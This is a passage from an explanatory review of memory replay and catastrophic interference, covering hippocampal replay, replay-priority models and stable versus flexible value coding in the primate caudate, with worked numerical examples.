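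Fragments of both competing sequences replayed during the active periods. Connections that took part in more than half of these periods generally grew stronger, while the others weakened. Many pairs of neurons had started with connections in both directions, one useful for each sequence. Sleep tended to strengthen one connection and weaken the other, and the number of working two-way connections fell to about 15% of its earlier level. The two sequences came to rely on largely different connections within the same 50 neurons. Interleaved training also separated the sequences, but less fully than sleep did, and improved performance less.

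This suggests how a brain might interleave memories it has not used in years. If traces of an old judgement remain in the connections, spontaneous activity could replay them without a hippocampus or stored examples. But sleep could not rescue the original once training on the reverse had erased it completely.

*Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* describes a similar result in another simulation. Training on a second task reduced performance on the first to 0.52, no better than chance, but alternating the new training with sleep prevented the loss.

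Neither simulation is evidence that animals' sleep does this. González and colleagues predicted that a rat trained to run one way on a belt and then the other would lose the effect of the first training and regain it after sleep, but they knew of no such experiment. The closest data came from rats running back and forth along a track, which is in effect interleaved training. In those rats, different hippocampal neurons became specific to each direction, much as in the model.

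### Do people escape interference?

People seem to forget less severely than simple networks. In Barnes and Underwood's word-pair study, people could still recall more than half of the old pairs after their recall of the new ones had stopped improving. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost nearly all the old pairs before it got a single new one right.

People can even benefit from a training schedule that causes catastrophic forgetting in neural networks. In *Comparing Continual Task Learning in Minds and Machines*, Flesch and colleagues (2018) had people sort pictures of trees by leafiness in one context and by branchiness in another. People who practised one rule at a time did better on a later mixed test than people who practised both together. Neural networks trained one rule at a time forgot the first rule. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* makes a similar comparison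 using two chains of events that shared every state except the first but linked the shared states differently. A recurrent network with no mechanism for representing each chain separately suffered catastrophic interference when trained on alternating blocks of 40 examples of each chain.

According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, people tend to learn better from blocked practice when a task follows short rules, and from interleaved practice when it doesn't. One explanation is that people can work out short rules explicitly and keep them separate, whereas they learn other tasks gradually, in a way that is more vulnerable to interference.

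Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, found that people can suffer badly from interference even when what they learn follows a rule. About 300 people learned where plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The rule was that the winter position was always at a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120° clockwise. They then learned new plants for which the angle was the same, 30° different or 180° different, and finally went back to the original plants. A matched neural network for each person trained on the same trials.

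Both people and networks started the second task better when its rule was similar to the first task's rule. When they returned to the original plants, both showed more interference from the 30° change than from the 180° change. After the 30° change, the networks reused their existing representation and then applied the new rule to the old plants, whereas after the 180° change they built a separate representation and kept the old rule.

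People varied much more than these networks did. In the 30° group, 47.5% mostly used the new rule on the old plants, and the rest mostly went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues called the two groups lumpers and splitters. They differed in other ways too:

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy at the start of the second task | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter position they were never shown | 0.81 | 0.69 |
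| Accuracy on summer positions, which they had to memorise | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Correctly recalled in which half of the study a plant first appeared | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Splitters mostly avoided interference, but they were worse at applying what they knew to new cases. Networks with larger starting weights behaved more like splitters because they represented the two tasks more distinctly.

The study doesn't settle whether people lose old learning over longer periods, because the tasks followed one another closely and left little opportunity for consolidation. Participants who used the new rule on an old plant may also have still remembered the old rule. They received no feedback on winter positions during the retest, so they might have assumed that the rule had changed. Still, the results make it hard to claim that human learning is immune to interference.

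### Learning quickly when the new fits the old

In the 1995 theory, the cortex learns slowly, whatever the material. Tse and colleagues (2007) challenged this with an experiment on rats that had spent weeks learning which flavour of food went with which place in an arena. The rats could then learn new pairs in a single trial, and they remembered them even when the hippocampus was damaged just two days later. They still needed the hippocampus to learn the new pairs, but the transfer to the cortex had taken days rather than weeks.

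Gaskell explains such cases by overlap with prior knowledge, which also protected McRae and Hetherington's pretrained networks. He cites a simulation in which a single network quickly learned new material that fitted what it already knew, without much interference. He also describes patients with hippocampal damage who played a game that involved describing abstract shapes to a partner. The patients settled on short labels that drew on words and ideas they already had, such as "siesta man" for a figure that looked like a man lying against a tree, and kept using them for six months to two years.

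Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) revised the theory in *What Learning Systems Do Intelligent Agents Need?* They accepted that the cortex can learn quickly when new material fits its existing knowledge. They also proposed that the hippocampus has some ability to generalise, by linking separately stored experiences that share elements. Finally, they argued that replay can favour important experiences, such as rewarded ones, over merely frequent ones.

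Under the revision, an evaluator can easily add a new berry that tastes much like other berries. But a familiar berry that has started to make people ill contradicts what the evaluator has learned, so it still requires slow, interleaved learning, just when a quick change would be most useful. The hippocampus can help by storing the particular bad experience while the cortex learns.

Zeng, Diekmann and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning*, compared two uses of memory in simulated agents that had to find a goal in a maze. One agent used its memories directly, by recording the best total reward that had followed each action. Another replayed its experiences to train a neural network. The direct method was typically faster, but replay could perform better in the end. In their version of the direct method, the recorded value of an action could rise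 but never fall, so an agent using it would keep favoring a route that no longer led to the goal.

### When more replay makes judgements worse

Replay can also teach the cortex things it would be better off not learning. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun et al., 2023) studies this with three connected networks. A "teacher" represents the environment and produces examples, each pairing an input with an output that is partly predictable and partly noise. A "notebook" represents the hippocampus and stores a small batch of these examples. A "student" represents the cortex and learns from the examples as the notebook repeatedly reactivates them.

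The notebook recalled its examples accurately from the beginning but predicted new ones poorly, no matter how predictable the teacher was. The student slowly learned to reproduce the stored examples too. This also improved its predictions about new examples when the teacher was fully predictable, but when the teacher was noisy, continued replay eventually made those predictions worse because the student was overfitting, or learning the noise in the stored examples.

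A student with a single weight, much simpler than theirs, shows why. Suppose replay moves the weight from zero toward the value that best fits the stored examples. That value is the teacher's true weight plus an error caused by noise. Let the true weight have an average square of 1, and let the noise error be independent of it with an average of zero and a variance of N. If replay has moved the student's weight a fraction a of the way, its expected squared error is

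(1 − a)² + a²N

The first term is what the student has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has absorbed. The total is smallest at a = 1/(1 + N).

| Noise variance N | Best point to stop | Error at that point | Error after unlimited replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.80 | 4 |

A student that learned nothing would have an error of 1. With N = 4, unlimited replay therefore produces four times the error of no replay, even though the student reproduces the stored examples as closely as it can.

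Sun and colleagues proposed that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this helps it generalise. The unpredictable parts would stay in the hippocampus, which could explain why some memories seem to depend on it indefinitely. Their model shows what an ideal learner would do, but it is less clear how a brain could tell which experiences were predictable, especially after only a few of them.

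*Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* proposes a different filter, which favours memories that experience has reinforced repeatedly. The two filters could give different results for a lesson that is reliable but rare, such as that a berry found in only one valley always causes illness.

### What the two systems cost

Much of the replay in these theories happens during sleep or quiet rest, when an animal can't forage and is slower to notice predators. The new memory also depends on the hippocampus until consolidation is well advanced, so damage there can destroy it.

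The hippocampus gives each event a separate code, which is an inefficient way to store a large body of knowledge, and the changes in connection strength that probably underlie its memories last only days to weeks in experiments. In McClelland and colleagues' account, a memory lasts only if the cortex learns it before the hippocampal trace fades. Suppose the hippocampus replays the oyster dinner ten times on the first night and 10% less often each night after that, for a total of 100 replays. If the cortex needs 50 replays to learn that oysters can cause illness but 300 to learn which restaurant served them, only the general lesson will last.

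The cortex most easily retains details shared with many other experiences, because it already represents much of what they require. Arbitrary details, such as the name of the restaurant, tend to disappear. This often helps an evaluator, since past experience with oysters in general is a better guide to the next plate than what happened one evening. It does harm when the arbitrary detail marks the real danger. McClelland and colleagues saw no reason why the cortex couldn't keep even a one-off, arbitrary event, provided the hippocampus replays it often enough.

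## Does hippocampal replay maintain learned values as well as memories?

The theory of complementary learning systems was first developed to explain knowledge and memory, such as what a penguin can do or where a rat once received a shock. Values are a separate problem, because a rat may remember exactly where a feeder is but have an outdated estimate of how good the food is. Much of the brain's evaluation happens outside the hippocampus, in regions such as the ventral striatum, whose neurons respond to rewards and cues that predict them, and the amygdala, which is important for fear.

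Replay could train these evaluators by reactivating the memory of a place together with the reward or punishment the animal met there. It could also protect them by reactivating old judgements often enough to stop new learning from overwriting them. Animal experiments support the first idea fairly well but have hardly tested the second.

### How researchers record replay

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. As a rat runs down a corridor, the cells with fields along it fire one after another. Researchers record this firing with bundles of wires thinner than a hair, and use software to separate the signals of neighbouring neurons by the shape of their electrical pulses.

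When the rat pauses or enters slow-wave sleep, its hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast electrical oscillation that last about a tenth of a second. During a ripple, place cells can fire again in the order of an earlier run, or in the opposite order, but many times faster. Replay may be useful for learning because of this compression. Some connections strengthen when one neuron fires just before another. If the rat passes a place four seconds before it gets a reward, a neuron that fires at that place and one that fires at the reward are active too far apart in time for this to happen. In replay, the same neurons can fire within a fraction of a second of each other.

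Neurons may also fire together for reasons unrelated to recent experience, so researchers compare rest after a task with rest before it. Lansink, Goltstein and colleagues (2009), in *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information*, calculated how strongly the firing of each pair of neurons was correlated before the task (B), during it (T) and afterwards (A). They then compared these patterns of correlation. If r(T, A) is the similarity between the patterns in T and A, their measure of replay is

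explained variance = [(r(T, A) − r(T, B) · r(A, B)) / √((1 − r(T, B)²)(1 − r(A, B)²))]²

Explained variance is the share of the pattern after the task (A) that the pattern during the task (T) accounts for, once the pattern from before the task (B) is controlled for. If the correlations are r(T, A) = 0.5, r(T, B) = 0.2 and r(A, B) = 0.3, the explained variance is 22%. Swapping A and B gives a control value, here 0.4%, and a large gap between the two values is evidence of replay.

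### Replaying a place with its reward

Lansink and colleagues used this measure on four rats that ran around a triangular track with three wells. On each lap, one well held a drop of sugar solution, vanilla dessert or chocolate mousse. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus and ventral striatum at the same time, and looked only at pairs of neurons with one in each region.

Over 21 sessions, the explained variance averaged 9.7%, against a control value of 1.4%. In the 192 pairs that combined a place cell with a striatal neuron that responded at the wells, it was 22.9%, against a control value of 0.1%. Pairs with only one of these properties, or neither, showed no significant replay. The hippocampal neuron fired first in 36 of the 43 pairs that kept the same order on the track and at rest. Replay ran about ten times faster than the original events and linked some neurons that had fired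 more than four seconds apart on the track.

An evaluator learning to predict reward from place would need this order, with place before reward. But the order doesn't prove that the hippocampus drove the striatum, since a third region could have activated both with different delays. Lansink and colleagues regarded the causal role of replay as unproven.

In 2017 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues reported similar coordination after an unpleasant experience. Their rats ran back and forth along a track and received a puff of air at one point, in one direction only. The researchers moved the puff between sessions, and the rats learned each new location. During non-REM sleep afterwards, neurons in the hippocampus and the basolateral amygdala repeated their joint activity patterns from the run, most strongly during ripples. The repetition was stronger for the direction with the puff than for the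 safe one. That difference was not statistically significant when the analysis included every type of neuron rather than only the main excitatory type, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the coordination itself.

### Reward, surprise and reverse replay

Replay in reverse order is a particularly efficient way to train values. Take the corridor from earlier, where rooms A and B lead to room C and its reward of 10, and suppose that all three estimates start at zero. If each update moves an estimate all the way to its target, the first forward replay of A, B and C changes only C's estimate, because the targets for A and B are based on estimates that are still zero. It takes three forward replays to reach the correct values of 8.1, 9 and 10, but only one reverse replay, which updates C first, then B from C's new estimate, and then A from B's.

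Foster (2006) suggested how a brain might do something similar. Dopamine rises quickly when a rat reaches food and then fades. If the rat's place cells replay its path in reverse during this time, the cells for places nearest the food fire while dopamine is high, and the cells for places farther away fire after it has dropped. This would create a gradient of value that rises toward the food, which the rat could later follow.

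If reverse replay trains values, reward should affect it. Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster tested this in *Reverse replay of hippocampal place cells is uniquely modulated by changing reward* (2016), using rats that ran between two ends of a straight track for a chocolate drink. They recorded more than 100 place cells at a time, and raised the amount of drink at one end in one experiment and lowered it in another. Reverse replay became more frequent when the reward grew and less frequent when it shrank, while the rate of forward replay stayed the same.

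Dopamine seems to help direct these replays. Kleinman and Foster (2025), in *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, silenced dopamine neurons in the midbrain of rats while changing the reward. Ripples still increased where the reward had grown, but they also increased sharply where it had not changed, and reverse replay increased with them. On familiar tracks, the increase where the reward had not changed disappeared, and ripples followed the reward prediction error even without the usual dopamine signal. A second source of information about reward must therefore be able to guide replay, at least in places the animal knows well.

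Large rewards are often surprising, so experiments like these leave open whether reward or surprise attracts replay. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, separated the two with a maze whose three arms gave the same reward with probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%. For a rat that has learned these odds, a reward produces a prediction error of only 0.25 in the best arm but 0.75 in the worst.

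The researchers fitted a Q-learning model to the choices of six rats over 22 daily sessions, then added simulated replay between sessions. Neither replaying past choices at random nor favouring rewarded ones improved the model's predictions overall. Replaying the choice with the largest recent error did improve them, even with one replay per night, though the researchers did not correct this test for multiple comparisons. The benefit vanished when they shuffled the trial order, so it depended on how the rats' behaviour had changed over time.

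Recordings from three more rats gave partial support. Among the pairs of hippocampal and striatal neurons that replayed most strongly, 32% included a striatal neuron that responded to reward, compared with 14% of the pairs that replayed least. The strongly replaying pairs had been most active together as the rat approached an arm where it expected a reward, which suggests that they replayed predictions rather than errors. Replay of errors appeared only in pairs within the striatum.

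In Roscow and colleagues' model, replay priority depends on the absolute size of the prediction error, so a disappointment gets the same priority as an equally large pleasant surprise. Ambrose and colleagues, however, found that reverse replay became less frequent when the reward shrank. Both could be right, because Roscow's group modelled replay between sessions, while Ambrose's group recorded it during pauses in the task. If disappointments do get less replay, an evaluator that relies on replay will be slower to learn that a good place has become bad.

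### Interfering with replay

Recordings can't establish that replay changes anything, so several groups have interfered with it. Ego-Stengel and Wilson (2010), in *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning in the rat*, trained rats each day on two identical navigation tasks, each followed by an hour of rest. The researchers disrupted hippocampal activity during ripples after only one of the tasks, and the rats learned that task less well. Because each rat did both tasks, differences between animals are an unlikely explanation. Girardeau, in *Neural mechanisms of memory consolidation during sleep*, likewise reports that suppressing ripples in sleep impairs performance on a spatial task. Kleinman and Foster cite work in which lengthening ripples improved learning.

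*Hippocampo-cortical coupling mediates memory consolidation during sleep* used timed electrical stimulation to strengthen the coordination between ripples and slower cortical rhythms. The treated rats remembered a spatial task well the next day, while the controls performed at chance.

These experiments test memory more than value. A rat that takes a wrong turn may have forgotten where the food is, or it may remember the place but no longer expect much reward there. Disrupting ripples could cause either problem.

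An experiment in mice comes closer to testing value. In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation*, De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) chose one place cell in each mouse. While the mouse slept, a computer responded to each firing of the cell by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway that mice will work to have stimulated. The pairing lasted an hour, and each mouse received nearly 600 stimulations on average, almost all in slow-wave sleep. Ripples took up only 1.4% of the time asleep, but 37% of the stimulations in slow-wave sleep occurred during them.

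When the mice woke, they went straight to the cell's place field and spent four to five times as long there as before. Stimulation that was too weak or too badly placed to be rewarding did not have this effect, and the preference was stronger in mice that found the stimulation more rewarding when awake. The main comparison used only five mice, without random assignment or blinding. All five changed in the same direction, but with so few animals the exact two-sided version of the test could not have given a p-value below 0.06. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the size of the effect and the controls.

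The mice had received no reward in that place while awake, so the firing during sleep must have carried enough information to attach value to the place. But the researchers supplied the reward signal themselves. Natural replay has no food or pain to correct it, so it must rely on a memory of the outcome or on the evaluator's own estimates. The experiment also created a false value, since the place field contained no reward. The preference faded by the third and fourth one-minute trials, presumably because the mice kept going there and finding nothing.

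### Gain times need

A brain has far more experiences than it has time to replay. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that it should replay whichever one would most increase future reward, according to the rule

priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal could expect per visit to a place if replay changed its choice there. Need is the number of times it expects to visit the place, with later visits discounted. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* (Mehrotra and Dubé, 2023) describes this count as a successor representation and reviews evidence that place cells encode something like it.

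Suppose a rat at a junction expects 5 units of reward from turning left and 4 from turning right. Replaying a memory of better food on the right would raise the second estimate to 6, so the rat would turn right and get 6 instead of 5, a gain of 1. The rat also wrongly expects a berry in a distant valley to be good. Replaying a memory of an old illness would correct the berry's value to −10, so the rat would leave it alone and get 0 instead of −10, a gain of 10. The table assumes one future visit to each place and a discount of 0.9 per step.

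| Memory | Gain | Steps until the visit | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better food at the junction | 1 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Illness from the valley berry | 10 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| A good meal that confirms the rat's usual choice | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The rule can account for both forward and reverse replay. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the last step before the reward. Once replay has updated that step, gain is highest for the step before it, so the sequence runs in reverse. Before the rat sets off, need is highest for the places just ahead, which favours forward replay.

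The bottom row of the table is the worrying one for protecting old values. If an animal always takes the action with the highest estimate, a memory that confirms its present choice has no gain and is never replayed. But interleaving protects a network by repeating what it has already learned, as in the penguin simulation. Under Mattar and Daw's rule, replay would repair an old value only after interference had damaged it enough to change a choice, and even then a low need could delay the repair.

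Mattar and Daw studied agents that moved between separate squares of a grid, where learning about one square need not disturb what was learned about another. Their rule for choosing what to replay works well for a learner without interference. A learner with shared connections would also have to consider how much future interference each replay prevents.

Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning*, doubt that a brain could calculate gain at all. It would have to try out an update for every stored experience, record the benefit and then undo the change. They propose a cheaper rule:

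priority = strength × similarity × (1 − inhibition)

Repetition and reward strengthen an experience. Similarity measures how close it is to the experience just replayed, taking walls into account, and inhibition briefly prevents the same experience from being replayed again. When replay ran mostly in reverse, simulated agents using these three factors learned mazes nearly as fast as agents using Mattar and Daw's rule. But the three-factor rule also favours common and well-rewarded experiences over rare ones, so it offers the valley berry little more protection.

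Real replay may be less narrow than either rule suggests. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay*, found that replay favoured a rat's current route just before the rat moved toward a reward and just after it arrived, but not during long periods of stillness. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations of previous navigation sequences* describes an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which rats in a two-loop maze replayed the loop they were not on as often as the one they were on. Such replay could refresh values that an animal isn't currently using. However, the other loop was still part of the same maze, which is a very different case from a food the animal hasn't tasted in years.

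### How selective replay distorts values

Selective replay can also make values wrong. Suppose an arm of a maze pays 1 unit with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its correct value is p. If replay picks rewarded visits w times as often as unrewarded ones, and the evaluator learns from replay alone, its estimate settles at

v = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Replaying surprising visits more often causes a different distortion. If the chance of replaying a visit is proportional to the size of its error, the estimate v settles where p(1 − v)² = (1 − p)v², which gives v = √p / (√p + √(1 − p)).

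| Correct value | Estimate if rewarded visits replay three times as often | Estimate if visits replay in proportion to their error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The arms stay in the right order in both cases, so a rat would choose between them as well as before. But replay that favours rewards makes every arm look too good, and replay that favours errors pulls the estimates toward the middle. The rat could then choose badly between an arm and something outside the maze, such as staying in its nest.

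One way to remove the bias is to shrink each update in proportion to how much replay over-samples that visit. If rewarded visits are replayed three times as often, for instance, their updates should be a third of the size. A computer can easily track the over-sampling, but it is unclear whether a brain does. Another solution is to use surprise only to choose which arm to replay, and then pick among visits to that arm regardless of their outcome. Roscow and colleagues' model works this way, although it favours recent visits. Real visits would also correct the estimates, but they would help least in places the animal rarely goes.

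### Evidence from people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they look for patterns of brain activity that return during rest. *Remembering rewarding futures*, a review and model of the hippocampus, cites a study by Gruber and colleagues on these patterns. Patterns from highly rewarded contexts returned preferentially during rest after learning, and their return predicted what people later remembered. Diekmann and Cheng also mention evidence that people replay poor choices as well as good ones. Replaying poor choices could help an evaluator retain information about what to avoid.

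Experimenters can prompt reactivation during sleep by playing a sound that the person heard while learning something earlier. In *Disarming emotional memories using targeted memory reactivation during rapid eye movement sleep*, Greco, Foldes and colleagues (2025) had people rate unpleasant pictures paired with sounds, then played half the sounds during REM sleep. In brain scans 48 hours after learning, the pictures paired with those sounds produced weaker responses in regions that process emotion, including the orbitofrontal cortex. In *Targeted memory reactivation in REM but not SWS selectively reduces arousal responses*, Hutchison, Pezzoli and colleagues (2021) had found weaker arousal after cues in REM sleep but not in slow-wave sleep.

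Here reactivation seems to have changed an evaluation rather than preserved it. The change may well have been an improvement, since the pictures were harmless. But arousal is only one part of how good or bad something seems, and sounds from a loudspeaker prompted the reactivation, so it was not spontaneous replay.

These results are hard to reconcile with the work on rats, in which Lansink's and Girardeau's groups found coordinated replay outside REM sleep. Cues in non-REM sleep have had little effect on emotional memory in people. *Targeted Memory Reactivation during Nonrapid Eye Movement Sleep Enhances Neutral, But Not Negative, Components of Memory* reports better memory for neutral material after one night but no benefit for emotional material. By contrast, Neuroscience News' *Sleep Strengthens Emotionally Charged Memories During Non-REM Phase* describes an experiment at RIKEN in Japan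 in which blocking signals from the amygdala during non-REM sleep disrupted memory, but blocking them during REM sleep did not. Non-REM sleep might preserve the memory of an event while REM sleep weakens the reaction to it, but the studies differ too much in method to settle this.

### Does replay protect old values?

The evidence that replay can change values is reasonably strong. Place and reward neurons replay together, reward affects how often replay happens, and pairing a place cell's firing with stimulation during sleep gave mice a new preference. The evidence is weakest for natural replay, because none of these experiments altered it and then measured value separately from memory.

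The claim that replay protects old values is stronger, and most of the evidence covers only the period soon after a task. Lansink and colleagues recorded replay of that day's task, which weakened over the following hour. The coordination between hippocampus and amygdala also faded within about an hour of non-REM sleep. Neither study tested whether the rats still replayed values they had learned months earlier. Replay may even speed up the overwriting of old values rather than protect them. When Roscow and colleagues swapped the best and worst arms, their model replaced its old values faster if it replayed the largest errors. This was useful because the old values had become wrong.

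A direct test would start by teaching rats that one place is good and giving them weeks to consolidate this. Some of the rats would then learn conflicting values for similar places, and the experimenters would disrupt ripples in half of these rats and half of the others. If replay protects old values, disruption should lower the value of the original place mainly in the rats that learned conflicting values. A separate memory test for the place would show whether they had lost the value or the memory. The result might also depend on where the brain stores the old value, since a circuit that new rewards barely change would need less protection.

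## How does the brain hold lasting values beside ones that change quickly?

Replay might protect an old value from new learning, but a brain could also store the value in connections that new rewards barely change. It would then need a second evaluator that learns faster, for foods and places whose value has changed. Monkeys seem to have both evaluators in the caudate nucleus, a long, curved structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Its thick front end is called the head, and its thin back end is called the tail.

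### Two ends of the caudate nucleus

Kim and Hikosaka (2013), in *Distinct basal ganglia circuits controlling behaviors guided by flexible and stable values*, used two forms of training to teach monkeys the values of computer-generated fractal patterns that had previously meant nothing to them.

In the task with switching values, the monkey saw the same two patterns repeatedly. Looking at one earned a drop of liquid, and looking at the other earned nothing. After 30 to 40 trials, the values swapped without warning.

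For fixed values, the monkey learned sets of eight patterns, four that always brought a reward and four that never did. It had 20 trials with each pattern per session and practiced the same set day after day. The researchers tested these values on a separate day, after more than four sessions. Any rewards during the test did not depend on which patterns appeared, so the monkey couldn't use them to relearn the values.

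The monkeys' eye movements showed that they had learned the patterns' values. When the two patterns whose values switched appeared together, the monkeys looked at the high-valued one in most trials. They also preferred patterns with fixed high values, even when looking at them earned nothing.

When values switched, neurons in the head of the caudate responded more to whichever pattern had recently brought a reward, but they hardly distinguished between patterns with fixed values. Neurons in the tail distinguished between patterns with fixed values but hardly between those whose values switched. Kim and Hikosaka then temporarily silenced each region with a drug. Silencing the head impaired only the monkeys' choices between patterns whose values switched, while silencing the tail impaired only choices between patterns with fixed values. A general loss of vision, motivation or eye control would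 have disrupted both kinds of choice, so each region must contribute something the other can't readily replace. However, the experiments measured only where monkeys looked, and an animal may use other circuits to decide what to eat.

The caudate head and tail also get different information. In *Flexible and Stable Value Coding Areas in Caudate Head and Tail*, Griggs, Kim and colleagues (2017) traced the inputs to both regions in two monkeys and found differences across several areas of the cortex and deeper brain.

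### Hundreds of values, kept for months

The tail of the caudate nucleus influences the eyes through the substantia nigra pars reticulata, whose neurons inhibit a midbrain area that triggers eye movements, so the eyes are freer to move when these neurons fire less. Hikosaka's laboratory recorded from 151 of them in two monkeys, one of which had learned 696 patterns and the other 648 over ten months. Half the patterns were paired with a large drop of liquid and half with a small one. About 86% of the neurons responded differently to the two kinds, generally firing less for high-valued patterns and more for low-valued ones. One neuron responded this way to 120 patterns, and the researchers saw no clear limit to the number.

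They then stopped showing some of the patterns for 108 to 165 days, while the monkeys went on learning others. They measured retention as the probability that a neuron responded less to a randomly chosen presentation of a high-valued pattern than to one of a low-valued pattern, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.77 for patterns last seen within 20 days and 0.74 for those unseen for more than 100 days, and the difference was not statistically significant.

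This is much better evidence of lasting value than the replay experiments, because old judgements were measured after months of new learning. But the new patterns didn't have to contradict the old ones. McCloskey and Cohen's network had to give different answers to nearly identical inputs. It is unclear how well the monkeys' neurons would have handled a new low-valued pattern that closely resembled an old high-valued one.

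The neurons' preferences grew slowly over the first several daily sessions and then levelled off. The monkeys' tendency to look at high-valued patterns grew at much the same rate, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two learning curves. Yamamoto, Kim and Hikosaka (2013), in *Reward Value-Contingent Changes of Visual Responses in the Primate Caudate Tail*, describe this habit of looking as a visual and motor skill. After the long break, the habit had weakened but the neurons' preferences had not, so an intact value in this circuit doesn't guarantee the matching behaviour.

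Hippocampal replay is probably not essential for this kind of learning. In earlier experiments, monkeys with damage to the hippocampus and amygdala could still learn over daily sessions which objects were rewarded, while damage to the caudate tail impaired this learning.

### Separate dopamine signals

Two evaluators could learn at different speeds because their synapses, the connections between neurons, respond differently to the same dopamine signal, or because they receive different signals. In *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail*, Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka (2014) traced the neurons that supply the head and tail of the caudate, using dyes that travel back along nerve fibres to the cells they come from. In both monkeys, separate groups of dopamine neurons supplied the two regions, with very few neurons supplying both. Tracing these connections couldn't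 show whether the groups carried different signals.

Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka (2015), in *Dopamine neurons encoding long-term memory of object value for habitual behavior*, found a type of dopamine neuron that retains the values a monkey learned in the past and isn't suited to tracking recent changes. These neurons project to the caudate tail. According to Kang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations*, they keep their memory of value for more than a year.

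Separate signals would avoid a problem like blocking, in which one cue already predicts the outcome accurately, so no error remains to drive learning about another cue. If the head and tail learned from the error in their combined prediction, the head would remove most of that error within a few trials and leave the tail little to learn from. With its own signal, the tail can keep learning after the head has finished.

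However, a dopamine neuron that responds to remembered value is not a straightforward source of correction. *Separate groups of dopamine neurons* proposes a loop that might explain the memory. The tail inhibits cells in the substantia nigra that inhibit the dopamine neurons, and these neurons send dopamine back to the tail. The tail's response to a valued object could therefore release the dopamine neurons from inhibition and increase the dopamine that reaches the tail. This resembles Byrnes's taste predictor when it uses its own output as a target, and it could preserve a false value as well as a true one. The loop is still a hypothesis, and Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka note that the head may have a similar loop but doesn't retain values for long.

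A dopamine neuron's memory span can also change within a trial. In another task with monkeys, dopamine neurons reflected a short history of past rewards when a trial began and a longer history when its outcome appeared.

### Lasting values in people

The division between head and tail could be specific to monkeys' gaze. Kang and colleagues looked for lasting values in people and in a different region, the ventral striatum, which researchers usually associate with expecting rewards and learning from recent changes in them.

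Twenty-six people spent five days learning which fractal patterns earned them 100 Korean won, lost them 100 won or did neither. Afterwards they looked longer at the winning patterns even when no money was at stake. In a control experiment, people did not look longer at patterns just because they had seen them more often. About three days after training, the researchers scanned 22 of the participants while the patterns appeared in the background of an unrelated task, pressing a button when a cross changed colour.

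After training, the ventral striatum responded more to winning patterns than to losing ones. The evidence for this difference is weak on its own (p = 0.027 one-sided, about 0.05 two-sided), but the increase from before training is more convincing. People whose ventral striatum came to respond more similarly to all the winning patterns also tended to look at them longer. The head of the caudate showed no comparable memory.

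Recordings from two monkeys about three weeks after training supported the scan results. Of 288 neurons in the ventral striatum, 30 responded to the patterns, and 21 of those responded more to patterns that had brought a reward. The same neurons did not distinguish harmless patterns from ones that had brought a puff of air. This memory would therefore help an animal return to good things but not avoid bad ones.

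In both species, the lasting values were clearest toward the back of the ventral striatum. *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory* describes the same pattern elsewhere in the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum and substantia nigra. *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence* reports that neurons with lasting values occupy relatively small regions, while those with flexible values are more widely spread, so lasting storage may not take much tissue.

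### When the two judgements disagree

An evaluator that new rewards barely change is also slow to adjust when something stops being rewarded. In Hikosaka's laboratory, the substantia nigra neurons that distinguished fixed values well were poor at tracking values that switched, scoring 0.58 in one monkey and 0.54 in the other on the same measure. Between the third and seventh trials after a switch, the first monkey already preferred the newly rewarded pattern, but its neurons still signalled a slightly higher value for the old one.

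Both circuits act on the same eye-movement area, so they can pull the eyes in different directions when their judgements differ. Suppose both give a fig tree a value of 1 and another tree a value of 0.6, and then the first tree stops fruiting. After each empty visit, the fast circuit lowers its value for that tree by half and the slow one by 1%. If the monkey goes to the tree with the higher weighted average of the two circuits' values, how soon it switches trees depends heavily on the weights.

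| Weight on the slow evaluator | Empty visits before the monkey changes trees |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 80% | 29 |
| 100% | 51 |

Relying entirely on the fast evaluator looks best here only because the tree really has stopped fruiting. If other monkeys had stripped it that morning, one empty visit would be a poor reason to abandon it. In *Parallel basal ganglia circuits for decision making*, Hikosaka, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2018) similarly criticize flexible choice for relying on recent and therefore limited experience.

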